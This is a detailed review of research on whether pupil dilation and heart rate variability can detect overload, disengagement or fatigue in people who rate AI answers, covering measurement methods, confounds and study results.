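Because light and resting size strongly influence pupil measurements, some researchers analyse how the pupil fluctuates. In 2000, Sandra Marshall introduced the Index of Cognitive Activity, a patented measure that *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response* describes as a way to filter out the light reflex. It uses wavelets, a mathematical method for splitting a signal into slow and fast components at each moment. The index counts abrupt widenings in the fast component, on the assumption that effort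 produces more of them.

Andrew Duchowski, Krzysztof Krejtz and colleagues published the Index of Pupillary Activity, an open alternative, in 2018. It also splits the signal with wavelets. It then finds local peaks in the fast component, discards those too small to distinguish from noise, and divides the number left by the length of the recording. A higher count per second is meant to indicate greater load. Their Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity, from 2020, compares slow with fast fluctuations, and its value should fall as load rises. Later versions replace the wavelets with simpler filters so that software can update the index while a person works.

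These indices are attractive for monitoring raters because they need no baseline before each item and should be less affected than average pupil size by gradual changes in room lighting. But the light reflex can still produce rapid changes in pupil size when a rater's gaze jumps between a white page and a dark menu. Missed blinks and camera noise also add rapid changes to the recording, so these indices depend even more on clean recordings than average size does.

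Fuhl, Zabel and colleagues (2023), in *A temporally quantized distribution of pupil diameters as a new feature*, use a simpler method for the same goal. They divide a recording into equal slices, rescale the pupil sizes in each slice to run from 0 to 1, and keep only measures of their spread. This removes the difference between people with naturally large and small pupils. They tested the method on 47 people who searched for objects in pictures, with and without time pressure and a counting task. A program used the pupil data to predict whether each person's average NASA-TLX score was low, medium or high. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 61% for the best result from a broad set of earlier eye-tracking measures.

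The evidence for this improvement is limited. The researchers set aside a fifth of the 188 recordings for testing, or about 38, so the gain amounts to three recordings. Each person also contributed four recordings, and the random split apparently did not keep them together, so the program may have been tested on some of the same people it learned from.

### One reading from one person

An experiment can find an effect in group averages even if many individual readings don't show it. If individual trends follow a bell curve, a rough estimate from the test statistics in the replication of Hess and Polt is that pupil size before the answer rose with difficulty in only about 62% of participants across the four original problems, and in about 73% across all twelve problems in the experiment. Chance would give 50%. Few pairs of AI answers differ in difficulty as plainly as the problems 7 × 8 and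 16 × 23.

Some people may also show little response. Neuroscience News' *Pupil Dilation Linked to Working Memory Capacity* reports on a memory test in which people had to recognize target items. High performers' pupils widened more for targets than for other items, but low performers' pupils showed little difference.

Combining many samples from the same person helps. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen cite a study that used pupil dilation to tell high from low load in a memory task with up to 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Brain recordings from the scalp reached 80%. Rest is also easy to tell from work. *An Experiment to Explore the Sensitivity of Measuring Mental Effort* (Dutka, Koles and Hercegfi, 2026) tested 48 people who played Tetris at four speeds. In the 28 recordings complete enough to analyse, average pupil size differed clearly between rest and play, but not significantly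 between the second and third speeds. Two neural networks correctly classified 98% of the playing time but only about two thirds of the resting time. The speeds always went from easy to nearly impossible, so time on the task may have contributed to the differences.

An overload flag for raters would have to work on people whose data was not used to build it. *GazeMind* (2026), a study from Meta's research laboratory and its partners, tested this with 152 people who wore eye-tracking glasses. They solved reasoning problems from a written text, played a card game and did a listening task, reporting their mental load aloud every 15 to 30 seconds. The researchers trained their models on 106 people and tested them on the other 46. The models classified load as low, moderate or high from five seconds of pupil size, blinks and eye movements.

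Seven standard models were right 33% to 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common levels. The researchers' own system reached 63%, or 65% on the reading task. It gave a language model rules for interpreting each task, a profile of the person from a short calibration session, and labelled examples of similar eye data from other people. The profile raised accuracy by about four percentage points and the examples by nearly 14, so personal calibration explains only a small part of the gain.

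The standard models' poor result may somewhat understate how well pupil size tracks mental effort. The researchers scaled the eye data against the whole group's average, so a person with naturally large pupils could look permanently overloaded. The load ratings were also imperfect, as they correlated only moderately with the intended difficulty (0.45). Still, the experiment is close to what monitoring a new rater would involve, and even the best system was wrong more than a third of the time. It was also predicting how people said they felt, which is easier to ask about than to infer and is not the same as whether they made a mistake.

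Aygun, Fu and colleagues, in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, try to separate the effects of light and mental effort on pupil size by fitting a model to each person. Participants wear a virtual reality headset whose screen brightens from black to white in 18 steps while a camera records how their pupils respond. The program uses these recordings to predict the pupil size that light alone should produce, and treats any departure from it as a possible sign of effort. A short practice task then sets a personal threshold, two standard deviations above the average of the processed signal. During the real work, the program checks whether the signal crosses the threshold within a window of about 30 seconds.

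This approach takes both light and individual differences into account, and human-robot teams performed better when the robots adapted to the detected load. But that improvement does not show how often the detector was right about a particular moment. The program also squares the differences between measured and predicted pupil size, so an unusually small pupil can trigger it as easily as an unusually large one. The conditions are also very different from reading at a desk, because the headset controls all the light reaching the eye.

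### What else changes the pupil

Even correctly measured dilation may have a cause other than mental effort. Emotion is the best-documented alternative. De Winter and colleagues found that words such as "demon" and "party" widened pupils more than calmer words such as "fragment" and "aroma". Line drawings of nudes, which avoided the problem of bright and dark areas, widened them by about 5% to 6%, roughly half as much as the multiplication problems. Drawings of babies and landscapes had almost no effect.

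Surprise and novelty also affect pupil size. The pupil widens when a sound breaks an established pattern, even if the listener has no difficult task. *Individual pupil size changes as a robust indicator of cognitive familiarity differences* links pupil size to how familiar people are with products in pictures, and *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity* examines dilations that accompany curiosity about a photograph. The storytelling study links pupil size to how vividly people imagine a scene.

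Drugs and age mostly affect the pupil over longer periods. Opioids narrow it, while amphetamines widen it. Everyday stimulants seem to matter less. De Winter and colleagues found no significant relation between pupil size and caffeine or smoking in the previous two hours. Pupils also shrink with age and may respond less to load. In one memory experiment that van der Wel and van Steenbergen describe, young people's pupils widened more as the search for remembered items got harder, but older people's did not, even though they took longer to respond.

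Comparing each rater's pupil size with their own baseline removes much of the influence of a steady dose of medication or a naturally small pupil. It can't remove the effects of emotion, surprise or curiosity, because these are reactions to the text and change with every pair of answers. For example, an answer that recommends mayonnaise as a weapon in a recipe might widen a rater's pupils because it is hard to judge or because it is surprising.

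## How well does heart rate variability track mental effort?

Heart rate variability usually falls when a person goes from resting to demanding mental work. It is a much less reliable sign that the work has become harder, and in one experiment it did not change while people's performance got clearly worse. The standard measures also require several minutes of recorded heartbeats, longer than many raters spend on a pair of answers.

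### How nerves time the heartbeat

The sinus node, a small patch of tissue in the heart wall, starts each beat. Without outside influence, it would produce roughly 100 beats a minute in a young adult. The vagus nerve, which belongs to the parasympathetic system, slows it, and sympathetic nerves speed it up. Vagal influence dominates at rest, so most people's resting pulse is well below 100.

The vagus nerve can change the timing of the next heartbeat or two, whereas sympathetic nerves take several seconds to have much effect. Rapid variation from one beat to the next therefore comes almost entirely from the vagus nerve. Much of this variation follows breathing. The vagus nerve slows the heart less as a person breathes in, which brings the beats closer together, and more as the person breathes out.

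Mental effort tends to reduce vagal influence and sometimes increases sympathetic influence, so the heart beats faster and more evenly. *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* (Ayres, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the link between effort and HRV as indirect. Effort raises blood pressure, and the body's response to higher blood pressure lowers HRV. Effort also makes people breathe faster, and quick breaths leave the heart less time to speed up and slow down. Blood pressure and breathing can both change for reasons unrelated to thinking.

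### From heartbeats to an index

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Each beat produces a sharp peak, and software measures the time between peaks in milliseconds. Optical sensors on a finger, ear or wrist detect the pulse of blood instead. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two methods give similar HRV traces, though wrist sensors make more errors when people move.

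The simplest index, SDNN, is the standard deviation of the intervals between normal heartbeats. It picks up slow drifts as well as quick changes. RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences, uses only the change from each interval to the next. For intervals of 800, 810, 790 and 805 ms, the successive differences are 10, −20 and 15 ms, so

RMSSD = √[(10² + (−20)² + 15²) / 3] = √241.7 ≈ 15.5 ms

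SDNN for the same four intervals is about 8.5 ms. If they came in rising order (790, 800, 805, 810), SDNN would still be 8.5 ms, but RMSSD would drop to about 7.1 ms, because successive intervals differ only slightly in a steady drift. This is why researchers treat RMSSD as an index of vagal influence.

Squaring the differences makes RMSSD very sensitive to recording errors. In a two-minute recording at 75 beats a minute, with a true RMSSD of 15.5 ms, a single missed beat would create one interval of about 1,600 ms and raise RMSSD above 90 ms. Software has to find and remove such intervals before calculating RMSSD.

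Other indices treat the series of intervals between heartbeats as a mixture of waves and measure how much each range of frequencies contributes to the variation. High-frequency power covers waves that repeat 9 to 24 times a minute (0.15 to 0.40 Hz). Normal breathing rates fall in this range, and the variation here comes mainly from the vagus nerve. Low-frequency power covers slower waves, which take about 7 to 25 seconds each (0.04 to 0.15 Hz) and partly reflect how the body regulates blood pressure.

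Many researchers interpret the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power (LF/HF) as the balance between sympathetic and vagal influence on the heart. Others dispute this because both sets of nerves contribute to low-frequency power. Slow breathing can also raise the ratio even if effort stays the same, because below nine breaths a minute the effect of breathing moves from the high-frequency band to the low-frequency one.

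The ratio of low- to high-frequency power can also stay about the same when mental effort changes both. Delliaux, Delaforge and colleagues (2019), in *Mental Workload Alters Heart Rate Variability, Lowering Non-linear Dynamics*, measured people's heart rate variability before and during a demanding computer task. Early in the task, average low-frequency power fell from 1,105 to 575 ms² and high-frequency power from 186 to 98 ms². Because both roughly halved, the ratio did not change significantly.

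### How long a recording has to be

Researchers usually calculate HRV from five minutes of heartbeats, and *Characterizing eye gaze and mental workload for assistive device control* classifies anything shorter as ultra-short. Recording length matters most for low-frequency power because the slowest waves in that band last 25 seconds. Five minutes contain twelve of these waves, while one minute contains only about two. Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2024), in *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, say frequency analysis requires at least five minutes of error-free recording.

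RMSSD needs less time, because a single minute supplies 60 or more differences between neighbouring intervals. According to *Effects on Heart Rate Variability of Stress Level Responses*, many researchers accept RMSSD from recordings shorter than five minutes. The paper also cites support for using standardized low- and high-frequency power in short recordings, so opinions on the minimum differ. In *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload*, Dias, Michael and colleagues (2026) used two-minute windows and cited earlier evidence that one to two minutes can be enough. But even if a short recording gives nearly the same value as a long one when a person is calm, it may still miss a brief rise in effort.

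Readers in the study by Broukhim and colleagues took about 79 seconds per pair of AI answers, so a five-minute HRV window would cover nearly four pairs and a two-minute window one and a half. HRV might therefore flag a bad stretch of work, but it could not identify a particular bad label. The specialists in *GDPval* averaged over an hour per comparison, which is long enough to measure HRV for each label. An average over the whole hour could still hide the few minutes in which someone lost track.

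### Rest versus work

The experiment by Delliaux and colleagues is a fairly well-controlled test of whether HRV falls during mental work, because people sat at a computer both at rest and during the task. For an hour, they had to report a letter's colour if it appeared in the upper half of a grid and whether it was a vowel or a consonant if it appeared in the lower half, so the rule kept changing. The researchers analysed data from 19 people. RMSSD averaged 20 ms at rest and 14 ms about a quarter of an hour into the task, but was back up to 18 ms by the end. SDNN fell from 57 to 39 ms over the same first period. Heart rate barely changed, from 82 to 81 beats a minute.

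Dias and colleagues found a larger change in more realistic work. They fitted chest straps to 72 US Air Force clinicians, who treated simulated patients in a mock aircraft. Median RMSSD fell from 34.4 ms at rest to 20.7 ms during the simulations, and median heart rate rose from 81 to 104 beats a minute.

The clinicians sat while resting but mostly stood while working, and standing lowers HRV even without mental effort. The researchers therefore looked at a three-minute simulated take-off, during which 28 clinicians sat and planned their patients' care. RMSSD was still 22.9 ms lower than at seated rest, so posture can't explain the whole effect. However, the clinicians were also talking to each other and had been standing a few minutes earlier.

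Lyu, Gu and colleagues pooled studies of competitive video gaming in a meta-analysis, *The acute effects of esports on heart rate variability* (2026). RMSSD differed between rest and play by 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.38. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to help much in judging a single reading. If the values follow a bell curve, someone comparing one person's resting RMSSD with another person's RMSSD during play could tell which was which only about 57% of the time. Comparing players with their own resting values should work better. Competitive play is also exciting, so mental effort may not account for all of the difference.

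### Easy work versus hard work

An overload signal has to distinguish manageable work from work that is too hard. Researchers often study such differences with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer task modelled on aircrew work. People watch lights and gauges, keep a target centred with a joystick, answer radio messages and manage fuel tanks. Pontiggia and colleagues reviewed 19 studies that compared easy and hard versions. The median event rate rose from 3 a minute in the easy versions to 23.5 in the hard ones, and the average NASA-TLX workload rating rose from 25 to 63 out of 100.

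The reviewers conclude that HRV is very sensitive to the difference between rest and work, but less sensitive to levels of difficulty within the same kind of task. In one 15-person experiment they describe, harder versions of the task did not change heart rate or the overall variation between beats, but they did raise low-frequency power and the LF/HF ratio.

In *Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), 26 male students did a similar task at three levels of difficulty, for three minutes each and in varying order. At the lowest level, they followed a moving target with a joystick and typed digits that appeared on the screen. The middle level added four dials to watch, and the highest also had them count red dots. The table shows the averages.

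| Measure | Low load | Medium load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | 21.7 mm | 23.5 mm | 26.1 mm |
| Digits answered | 104 | 77 | 41 |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 67.2 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| RMSSD | 47.1 ms | 46.2 ms | 47.0 ms |
| SDNN | 48.1 ms | 48.9 ms | 49.2 ms |

The drop in digits was partly due to the instructions, which told the students to put the other tasks first. But the students also followed the target less accurately, so the extra load did harm their performance. RMSSD and SDNN hardly changed. Heart rate rose slightly, and load had a statistically significant overall effect on it (p = 0.004), although no two load levels differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

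The researchers suggest that HRV becomes less sensitive once load is fairly high. Here, load was fairly high even at the lowest level, which combined two tasks. If this explanation is right, it is a serious problem for detecting overload, because HRV would stop responding just when a rater begins to fail. The three-minute recordings may also have been too short for some indices, but that is a weaker explanation for RMSSD.

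Heart rate also tracked workload better than HRV in a larger set of studies. *Detecting and Predicting Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability* (Wang, Houghton and Majumdar, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of real and simulated flying, including the one by Li and colleagues. The table counts the results the review lists for higher workload.

| Measure | Studies | Rose | Fell | No significant change |
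|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 15 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| High-frequency power | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| SDNN | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| RMSSD | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| LF/HF ratio | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A count like this can understate how well a measure works. The studies had between 7 and 35 participants, and about a third had ten or fewer, so some probably missed real effects. But in several studies that measured heart rate and HRV in the same people, heart rate was generally more sensitive.

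It is less clear that heart rate was responding to mental effort. Heart rate was highest during take-off and landing, but pilots in one of the studies rated a stretch of instrument flying as the most demanding. Danger or physical activity could explain the mismatch. Wang and colleagues also describe programs that estimate workload from heart data. The best was more than 90% accurate at distinguishing two levels of workload. With three levels, where guessing would be 33% accurate, one program stayed below 50%.

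The pattern may be different in office work, which is closer to what raters do. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) covers 35 studies of people in real or nearly real jobs. In a study of office workers, RMSSD fell and the LF/HF ratio rose with workload, but heart rate and SDNN did not change significantly. RMSSD also fell without a rise in heart rate in the letter task of Delliaux and colleagues. This may be because heart rate responds more to movement and danger, which are rare at a desk. But Li and colleagues' students were also at a computer, and they showed the opposite pattern.

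HRV may be particularly unsuitable for long reading tasks. Ayres and colleagues cite research in which HRV worked mainly for short, simple, tightly controlled tasks. In longer learning tasks, it could distinguish mental activity from inactivity, but not smaller differences in load. Long tasks include pauses, so the average mixes effort with rest. A rater who compares two long answers also alternates between hard thinking and easy reading.

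Ayres and colleagues reviewed 33 experiments that varied task complexity and found that eye measures were the most sensitive physiological signals, followed by heart and lung measures. People's own ratings of load had the highest validity of all. *Measuring mental workload using physiological measures*, another systematic review, concludes that no single physiological measure clearly distinguishes levels of mental workload.

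### People differ more than tasks do

Healthy people vary so much in HRV that a single threshold for everyone would be of little use. A quarter of the clinicians in the aircraft simulations had a resting RMSSD below 19.9 ms, which is lower than the group's median while working (20.7 ms). Another quarter had resting values above 56.3 ms. A threshold high enough to flag most of the clinicians while they worked would therefore also flag many of them at rest.

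Dias and colleagues show how much a personal baseline can matter. RMSSD during the simulations had almost no relation to how demanding the clinicians rated the work. After the researchers adjusted for resting RMSSD, lower values during work were associated with higher ratings of mental demand (coefficient −0.25, p = 0.005) and time pressure (−0.23, p = 0.003). Heart rate and the LF/HF ratio showed no such association, even after the same adjustment.

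The coefficient of −0.25 is modest. The researchers scaled each measure by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. If two clinicians had the same resting RMSSD but one had an RMSSD during work that was a full interquartile range lower, that clinician would on average rate mental demand only a quarter of an interquartile range higher. The analysis covered 56 clinicians and was one of many the researchers ran, so it needs repeating. It also used ratings of whole scenarios, so it doesn't show whether RMSSD can identify when someone was struggling.

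In the same analysis, higher resting RMSSD was associated with higher workload ratings. This might help explain an apparently contradictory result in *Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability Correlate with Clinical Reasoning Performance*, where people who reported more load from the difficulty of the material had higher RMSSD (a correlation of 0.69) and SDNN (0.71) during a test. If people with naturally high HRV tend to give higher ratings, a comparison between people could produce this pattern even though each person's HRV falls under load. Chance is also a strong possibility, since the correlations and their p-values imply a sample of only about nine people.

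### Breathing, emotion and other causes

Breathing is hard to separate from effort because effort affects the heart partly through breathing. Someone who starts to breathe more slowly while reading may show a higher RMSSD without working less hard. Researchers can record breathing with a chest belt and adjust for it statistically, but the adjustment may also remove part of the response to effort. Delliaux and colleagues let people breathe freely, so it is unclear how much of the fall in RMSSD came from changes in breathing.

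Speech also affects HRV because it disrupts breathing. It may have affected the readings from clinicians in the aircraft simulations, who had to coordinate with their teams, and from the clinical reasoning study, which recorded some people while they thought aloud. Most raters work silently, but the same problem would arise if researchers asked them to explain their choices aloud as they read.

Posture and movement should be less of a problem at a desk. When a person stands up, blood shifts towards the legs, and the body compensates by reducing vagal influence and raising heart rate. A rater who has just returned from a break may still show some of this effect. Movement may affect RMSSD less than heart rate. In the simulations, heart rate rose with most measures of the clinicians' movement, while RMSSD was almost unrelated to them.

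Caffeine, alcohol and recent exercise can also alter heart activity. Delliaux and colleagues told participants to avoid coffee, tea, alcohol and exercise for at least 24 hours beforehand, and started every session at 10 a.m. Their experiment does not show how much these precautions mattered, but a company could hardly require them of raters every working day. A coffee halfway through a shift is a bigger problem than a regular coffee habit, because it could change a rater's heartbeat after the baseline recording.

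Fitness also affects heart rate variability, but it changes slowly. Endurance training tends to strengthen vagal influence on the heart at rest, so a fit rater may have a much higher RMSSD than a less fit colleague who is coping equally well. As with pupil size, comparing each rater with their own baseline removes most of this difference.

Even with a personal baseline, emotion can be mistaken for mental effort. *Computational Psychometrics Using Psychophysiological Measures for the Assessment of Acute Mental Stress* describes a meta-analysis by Castaldo and colleagues in which the HRV measures SDNN and RMSSD fell during acute mental stress. The paper's experiment used mental arithmetic and the Stroop task to induce stress, but other researchers use the same tasks to induce mental effort. A fall in HRV during either task could therefore come from effort, stress or both. A rater's HRV could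 also fall because she is worried about her pay.

Some of these effects can outlast their cause. In one study that Wang and colleagues describe, pilots' LF/HF ratios stayed high for more than two hours after a flight, and the intervals between their heartbeats stayed short for up to five hours. A stressful morning could therefore distort a rater's baseline for hours.

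## Can the signals tell overload from hard work or fatigue?

Neither pupil size nor HRV reliably separates overload from hard work or fatigue. The pupil widens as a task gets harder, but it usually stops widening once the task exceeds what a person can manage, and it may narrow again if the person gives up. HRV falls when demanding work begins, but often rises over the next hour or two as people tire. A rater who has given up can have much the same pupil size and HRV as one who finds the work easy.

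### More digits than anyone can hold

Most adults can repeat a string of about seven digits in order, so researchers can overload them by reading out a longer one. In 1974, Peavler measured people's pupils during strings of various lengths and found that dilation levelled off when there was too much to remember. *Effort and pupil behaviour in visual search task* (Jynge, 2010) reports that this happened beyond nine digits.

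In *Pupillary responses index cognitive resource limitations*, Granholm, Asarnow and colleagues (1996) tested 22 students with strings of 5, 9 and 13 digits. Pupils widened as the load grew, changed little near the limit of memory, and began to narrow when the strings exceeded it. In *Pupillary Dilation as an Index of Task Demands*, Quirós, Crespo and Cabestrero (2009) gave 18 people a similar test with strings of 5, 8 and 11 digits, but found no narrowing. On the longest strings, pupils levelled off at the ninth digit and stayed wide until people began to repeat the digits.

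Peavler suggested that the plateau meant people had briefly suspended their effort, while Quirós and colleagues thought they might still be working actively. Someone who keeps rehearsing the first seven digits and ignores the rest is still working hard, and so is someone who tries to take in all eleven and loses most of them. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen say that when the pupil starts to narrow likely depends on whether the instructions stress continued rehearsal.

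In *Task-evoked pupillometry provides a window into the development of short-term memory capacity*, Johnson, Miller Singley and colleagues (2014) report pupil sizes digit by digit for 54 adults who heard 11 digits and 69 children, averaging ten and a half years old, who heard nine. The adults' average pupil diameter rose from 3.81 mm just before the digits to 4.14 mm at the eighth, then stayed between 4.13 and 4.15 mm. The children's rose from 3.99 mm to 4.21 mm at the sixth digit, then fell to 4.15 mm by the ninth. The researchers concluded that the children had begun to disengage.

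But the adults were overloaded as well. They recalled only 44% of the digits correctly, yet their pupils stayed wide. The children's pupils measured 4.15 mm both at the fourth digit, which was within the average child's memory span, and at the ninth, which was far beyond it. That measurement alone would not show whether a child had exceeded their span. The drop from the peak was also only 0.06 mm, while the standard deviation in pupil size between children was about 0.5 mm.

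### Digits that come too fast

Speed, as well as quantity, can overload people. In *Pupillary Size Changes During Information Processing Overload*, Edwards (1972) had ten people press the button that matched a digit on a display. He let them work at their own pace for 15 seconds to find their top speed, then presented digits at 50%, 75% and 125% of that speed for 15 seconds each. They did this once with two possible digits and once with four. The table shows the average change in pupil diameter from baseline.

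| Speed | Two possible digits | Four possible digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of top speed | +5.0% | +4.5% |
| 75% of top speed | +7.0% | +6.1% |
| Top speed | +8.7% | +10.0% |
| 125% of top speed | −5.0% | −4.4% |

Overload would be easy to detect if it typically shrank the pupil below baseline, as this result suggests. However, the overloaded run always came last, and in 5 of the 20 overloaded runs the pupils were still wider than baseline. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen cite a similar drop reported by Poock, but Poock supervised Edwards's thesis, so the two findings may not be independent.

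*The pupillary response to mental overload* (Velden and Juris, 1977) tested whether overload makes the pupil shrink. People chose between four alternatives at 75%, 100% and 125% of their top speed. Their pupils widened at all three speeds, even in overload. The amount of widening depended on speed only among the men, whose pupils also narrowed somewhat after a sharp initial increase. Given these results and those from the digit strings, a plateau is the safest expectation for someone who is overloaded but still trying. The pupil sometimes narrows after that, but probably not below its baseline size.

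### Speech that nobody can follow

Listening experiments show more clearly why dilation might fall. In *Cognitive processing load across a wide range of listening conditions*, 37 people listened to speech partly masked by other speech and understood from 0% to 99% of it. Dilation was largest when they could understand some of the speech, smaller when it was easy to follow, and slightly smaller when it was very hard. People who said they often gave up on the hardest speech had smaller dilations there than people who didn't.

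That last result suggests that the fall comes from giving up and not from overload itself. The result relies on self-reports, though, and those who gave up may have differed from the others in other ways. Giving up would still explain why the average fell only slightly, since the average combined people who had given up with people still straining to hear.

In *The "inverted-U" of cognitive effort across speech rates*, O'Leary, Zavlun and colleagues (2025) overloaded listeners by speeding up recorded speech. They asked 32 young adults to repeat nine-word sentences played at four speeds. At the fastest speed, 1,486 words a minute, the listeners recalled almost nothing and their pupils widened little. Their pupils widened more at intermediate speeds, where they recalled about half the words.

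At the normal speed of 146 words a minute, dilation fell again for sentences with simpler grammar, such as "Girls with big black backpacks that leave boys are harsh". It stayed high for versions with the same meaning in a harder word order, such as "Boys that girls with big black backpacks leave are harsh", although people recalled most of those too. A rater who is following a dense argument could therefore have pupils as wide as someone who is catching only half of what she hears.

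The small response at the fastest speed is harder to interpret because a nine-word sentence lasted only about a third of a second, which left little to respond to. The researchers measured pupils after each sentence ended to reduce this problem. Unintelligible speech also differs from difficult text because effort can't recover missing sounds, whereas a rater can always reread a paragraph and may keep trying for much longer than a listener would.

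### When effort stops paying

Motivational intensity theory, which Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self set out in 1989, may explain these curves. It assumes that people avoid wasting effort. They put in as much as a task demands, so effort grows with difficulty until success seems impossible or not worthwhile, and then they stop trying. *In a Concurrent Memory and Auditory Perception Task, the Pupil Dilation Response* gives a similar account of listening, in which people try hardest at intermediate difficulty because they feel able to succeed and think it worthwhile.

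A rater who is paid the same amount for every pair may be able to make a comparison that needs twenty minutes of checking, but not find it worthwhile. A bonus for accuracy could persuade her to keep going, but it would not help her judge a mathematical proof she could not understand.

For tasks with no fixed standard of success, the theory instead predicts that effort depends mainly on how much the result matters to the person. Preference labelling is often such a task, since a rater can choose an answer after ten seconds or ten minutes and may never learn whether she was right. Her pupil size might then reflect how much she cares more than how hard the pair is to compare.

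A weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any result. If pupils stay wide in overload, this can be taken as a sign that people still thought they could succeed, and if pupils narrow, as a sign that they gave up. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen warn of a similar circularity in explaining performance by effort, since a slow response may mean that the task required a lot of effort or that the person put in too little. To test the theory, researchers have to measure or change what people think of their chances and of the reward, and they can start by asking listeners whether they gave up.

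People can also avoid effort by skipping part of a task. Jynge describes a 1985 study by Clark, Barr and Dunham in which people repeated speech aloud as they heard it. Dilations were much larger at 100 words a minute than at 60. But the faster group's dilations were lower in the first of three blocks, possibly because people were skipping words. If so, the pupil responds only to the words a person processes. A rater who skips half of a long answer might show little load for the same reason.

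### Hours into the work

HRV tends to change in the opposite direction as mental work continues. In *Enhanced cardiac vagal tone in mental fatigue* (Matuz, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021), 20 students saw a door and heard a letter on each trial, and had to report whether either matched the one from two trials earlier. They did 1,500 trials without a break, which took about an hour and a half. Another 21 students watched documentaries.

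At the start, the students doing the task had higher heart rates and lower RMSSD than those watching documentaries, after adjustment for resting values. Over the next hour and a half, their heart rates fell and their RMSSD rose, while RMSSD in the documentary group did not change significantly. Delliaux and colleagues' participants showed a similar rebound in RMSSD. In the doorkeeper task, students whose RMSSD rose more also reported more fatigue afterwards. The correlation was 0.51, but with only 20 people the true value could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.8.

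The students still seemed to be trying as their RMSSD rose. Their combined score for speed and accuracy improved until the third of the five blocks and then held steady. They also continued to slow down after mistakes, which suggests that they still cared about their answers. However, their reaction times became more erratic, and they did clearly better after a 12-minute break, so they were probably working below their best before it. A system that took rising RMSSD as a sign of disengagement would have wrongly flagged them.

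Other research mostly supports the finding that RMSSD rises with fatigue. The meta-analysis *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue* found higher RMSSD and low-frequency power, but lower SDNN. A systematic review cited in *Individual Patterns of Heart Rate Variability During Prolonged Cognitive Load* (Borovkova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found that RMSSD and low-frequency power rose most consistently, while results for high-frequency power were mixed. This difference is puzzling because RMSSD and high-frequency power are both supposed to reflect vagus nerve activity.

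Long periods of sitting may account for part of the change. In *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task*, heart rate started to fall significantly only in the fourth of five blocks of work. When people went back to work after a break, their heart rates were lower than during the break, although work would be expected to raise them. Matuz and colleagues' documentary group sat for just as long as the doorkeeper group, and several of its HRV measures also rose, but by less. This suggests that sitting is not the whole explanation.

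Borovkova and colleagues tested more directly whether HRV changes when work gets worse. Forty-eight students worked in 15-minute blocks, either repeatedly subtracting 7 from a number or watching for certain symbols in certain positions. They stopped when they wanted to, or after four hours. The researchers compared each block's speed and accuracy with the student's own average, and defined the fatigue phase as a lasting decline at the end of the session. This phase appeared in 84% of students during subtraction and 89% during the symbol task. Neither heart rate nor any of the HRV measures changed significantly when students went from performing well to the fatigue phase. The significant changes came earlier, when students were settling into the task.

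The study did not analyse RMSSD, the index that seems to respond most consistently to fatigue, and it may have missed small effects. The start of the fatigue phase also depended on when each student stopped, because the average covered the whole session. Even so, the students were clearly doing worse than before, and the usual heart measures did not clearly show it.

The students' heart rates also reacted inconsistently. Of the 35 who did both tasks, 17 started one with a heart rate at or above their resting level and the other with a heart rate below it. This is a problem for personal calibration, because a pattern learned while a rater compares recipes might not apply when she checks computer code.

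Pupil dilation can shrink over a work session because of learning as well as fatigue. In *Pupil Responses as Indicators of Learning and Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Zanardi, Nenna and colleagues, 2024), fewer than 20 students assembled parts with a robot arm three times, then three more times while subtracting 3s in their heads. Average dilation fell from 0.48 to 0.34 to 0.18 mm over the first three rounds, and from 0.70 to 0.43 to 0.42 mm over the next three. The students got faster without making significantly more errors, so the researchers attributed the fall to learning. Learning seems more likely than fatigue, but the pupil data would look the same in either case.

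### The expected readings

The table shows the readings that these findings suggest for a rater in each state. It combines separate experiments, none of which measured both signals in all five states. Support is good where several experiments agree, fair where they partly conflict, and weak where the entry is mostly an inference.

| State | Pupil dilation | Support | RMSSD | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
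| Easy work | Small | Good | At or somewhat below resting level | Weak |
| Hard but successful work | Large | Good | Below resting level | Good |
| Overload with continued effort | Large, but no longer growing | Fair | Below resting level | Weak |
| Disengagement | Small | Fair | Rising towards resting level | Weak |
| Fatigue | Smaller than earlier in the session | Weak | Higher than earlier in the session | Fair |

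A simple threshold would often flag the wrong people. Suppose a company discards any label given while the rater's pupils are more than 5% wider than baseline. In Edwards's data, this rule would flag 15 of the 20 runs in which people worked at their own top speed, but only 3 of the 20 in which they were overloaded. If Velden and Juris are right that pupils stay wide in overload, the rule would catch more overloaded raters but still flag many who were coping with hard work.

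Flagging small dilations instead would catch raters who had given up, but also everyone working on an easy pair. A threshold for RMSSD has the same problem, because flagging low values would catch people who are concentrating, and flagging high values would catch those who are relaxed, tired or no longer trying.

### Combining signals, context and time

A monitoring system could combine both signals with information about the pair and how long the rater has been working, rather than depend on one threshold. For example, small dilations would be more suspicious on a pair that took other raters a long time, and a slow rise in RMSSD would be a more plausible sign of fatigue in the third hour than in the first ten minutes.

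This should help to distinguish disengagement from easy work, although a pair that others find hard may be easy for an expert. The system would also need to account for deadlines. *Pupil dilation during memory encoding reflects time pressure* reports larger dilations when people had to decide quickly, even though they later recognized the items about equally well.

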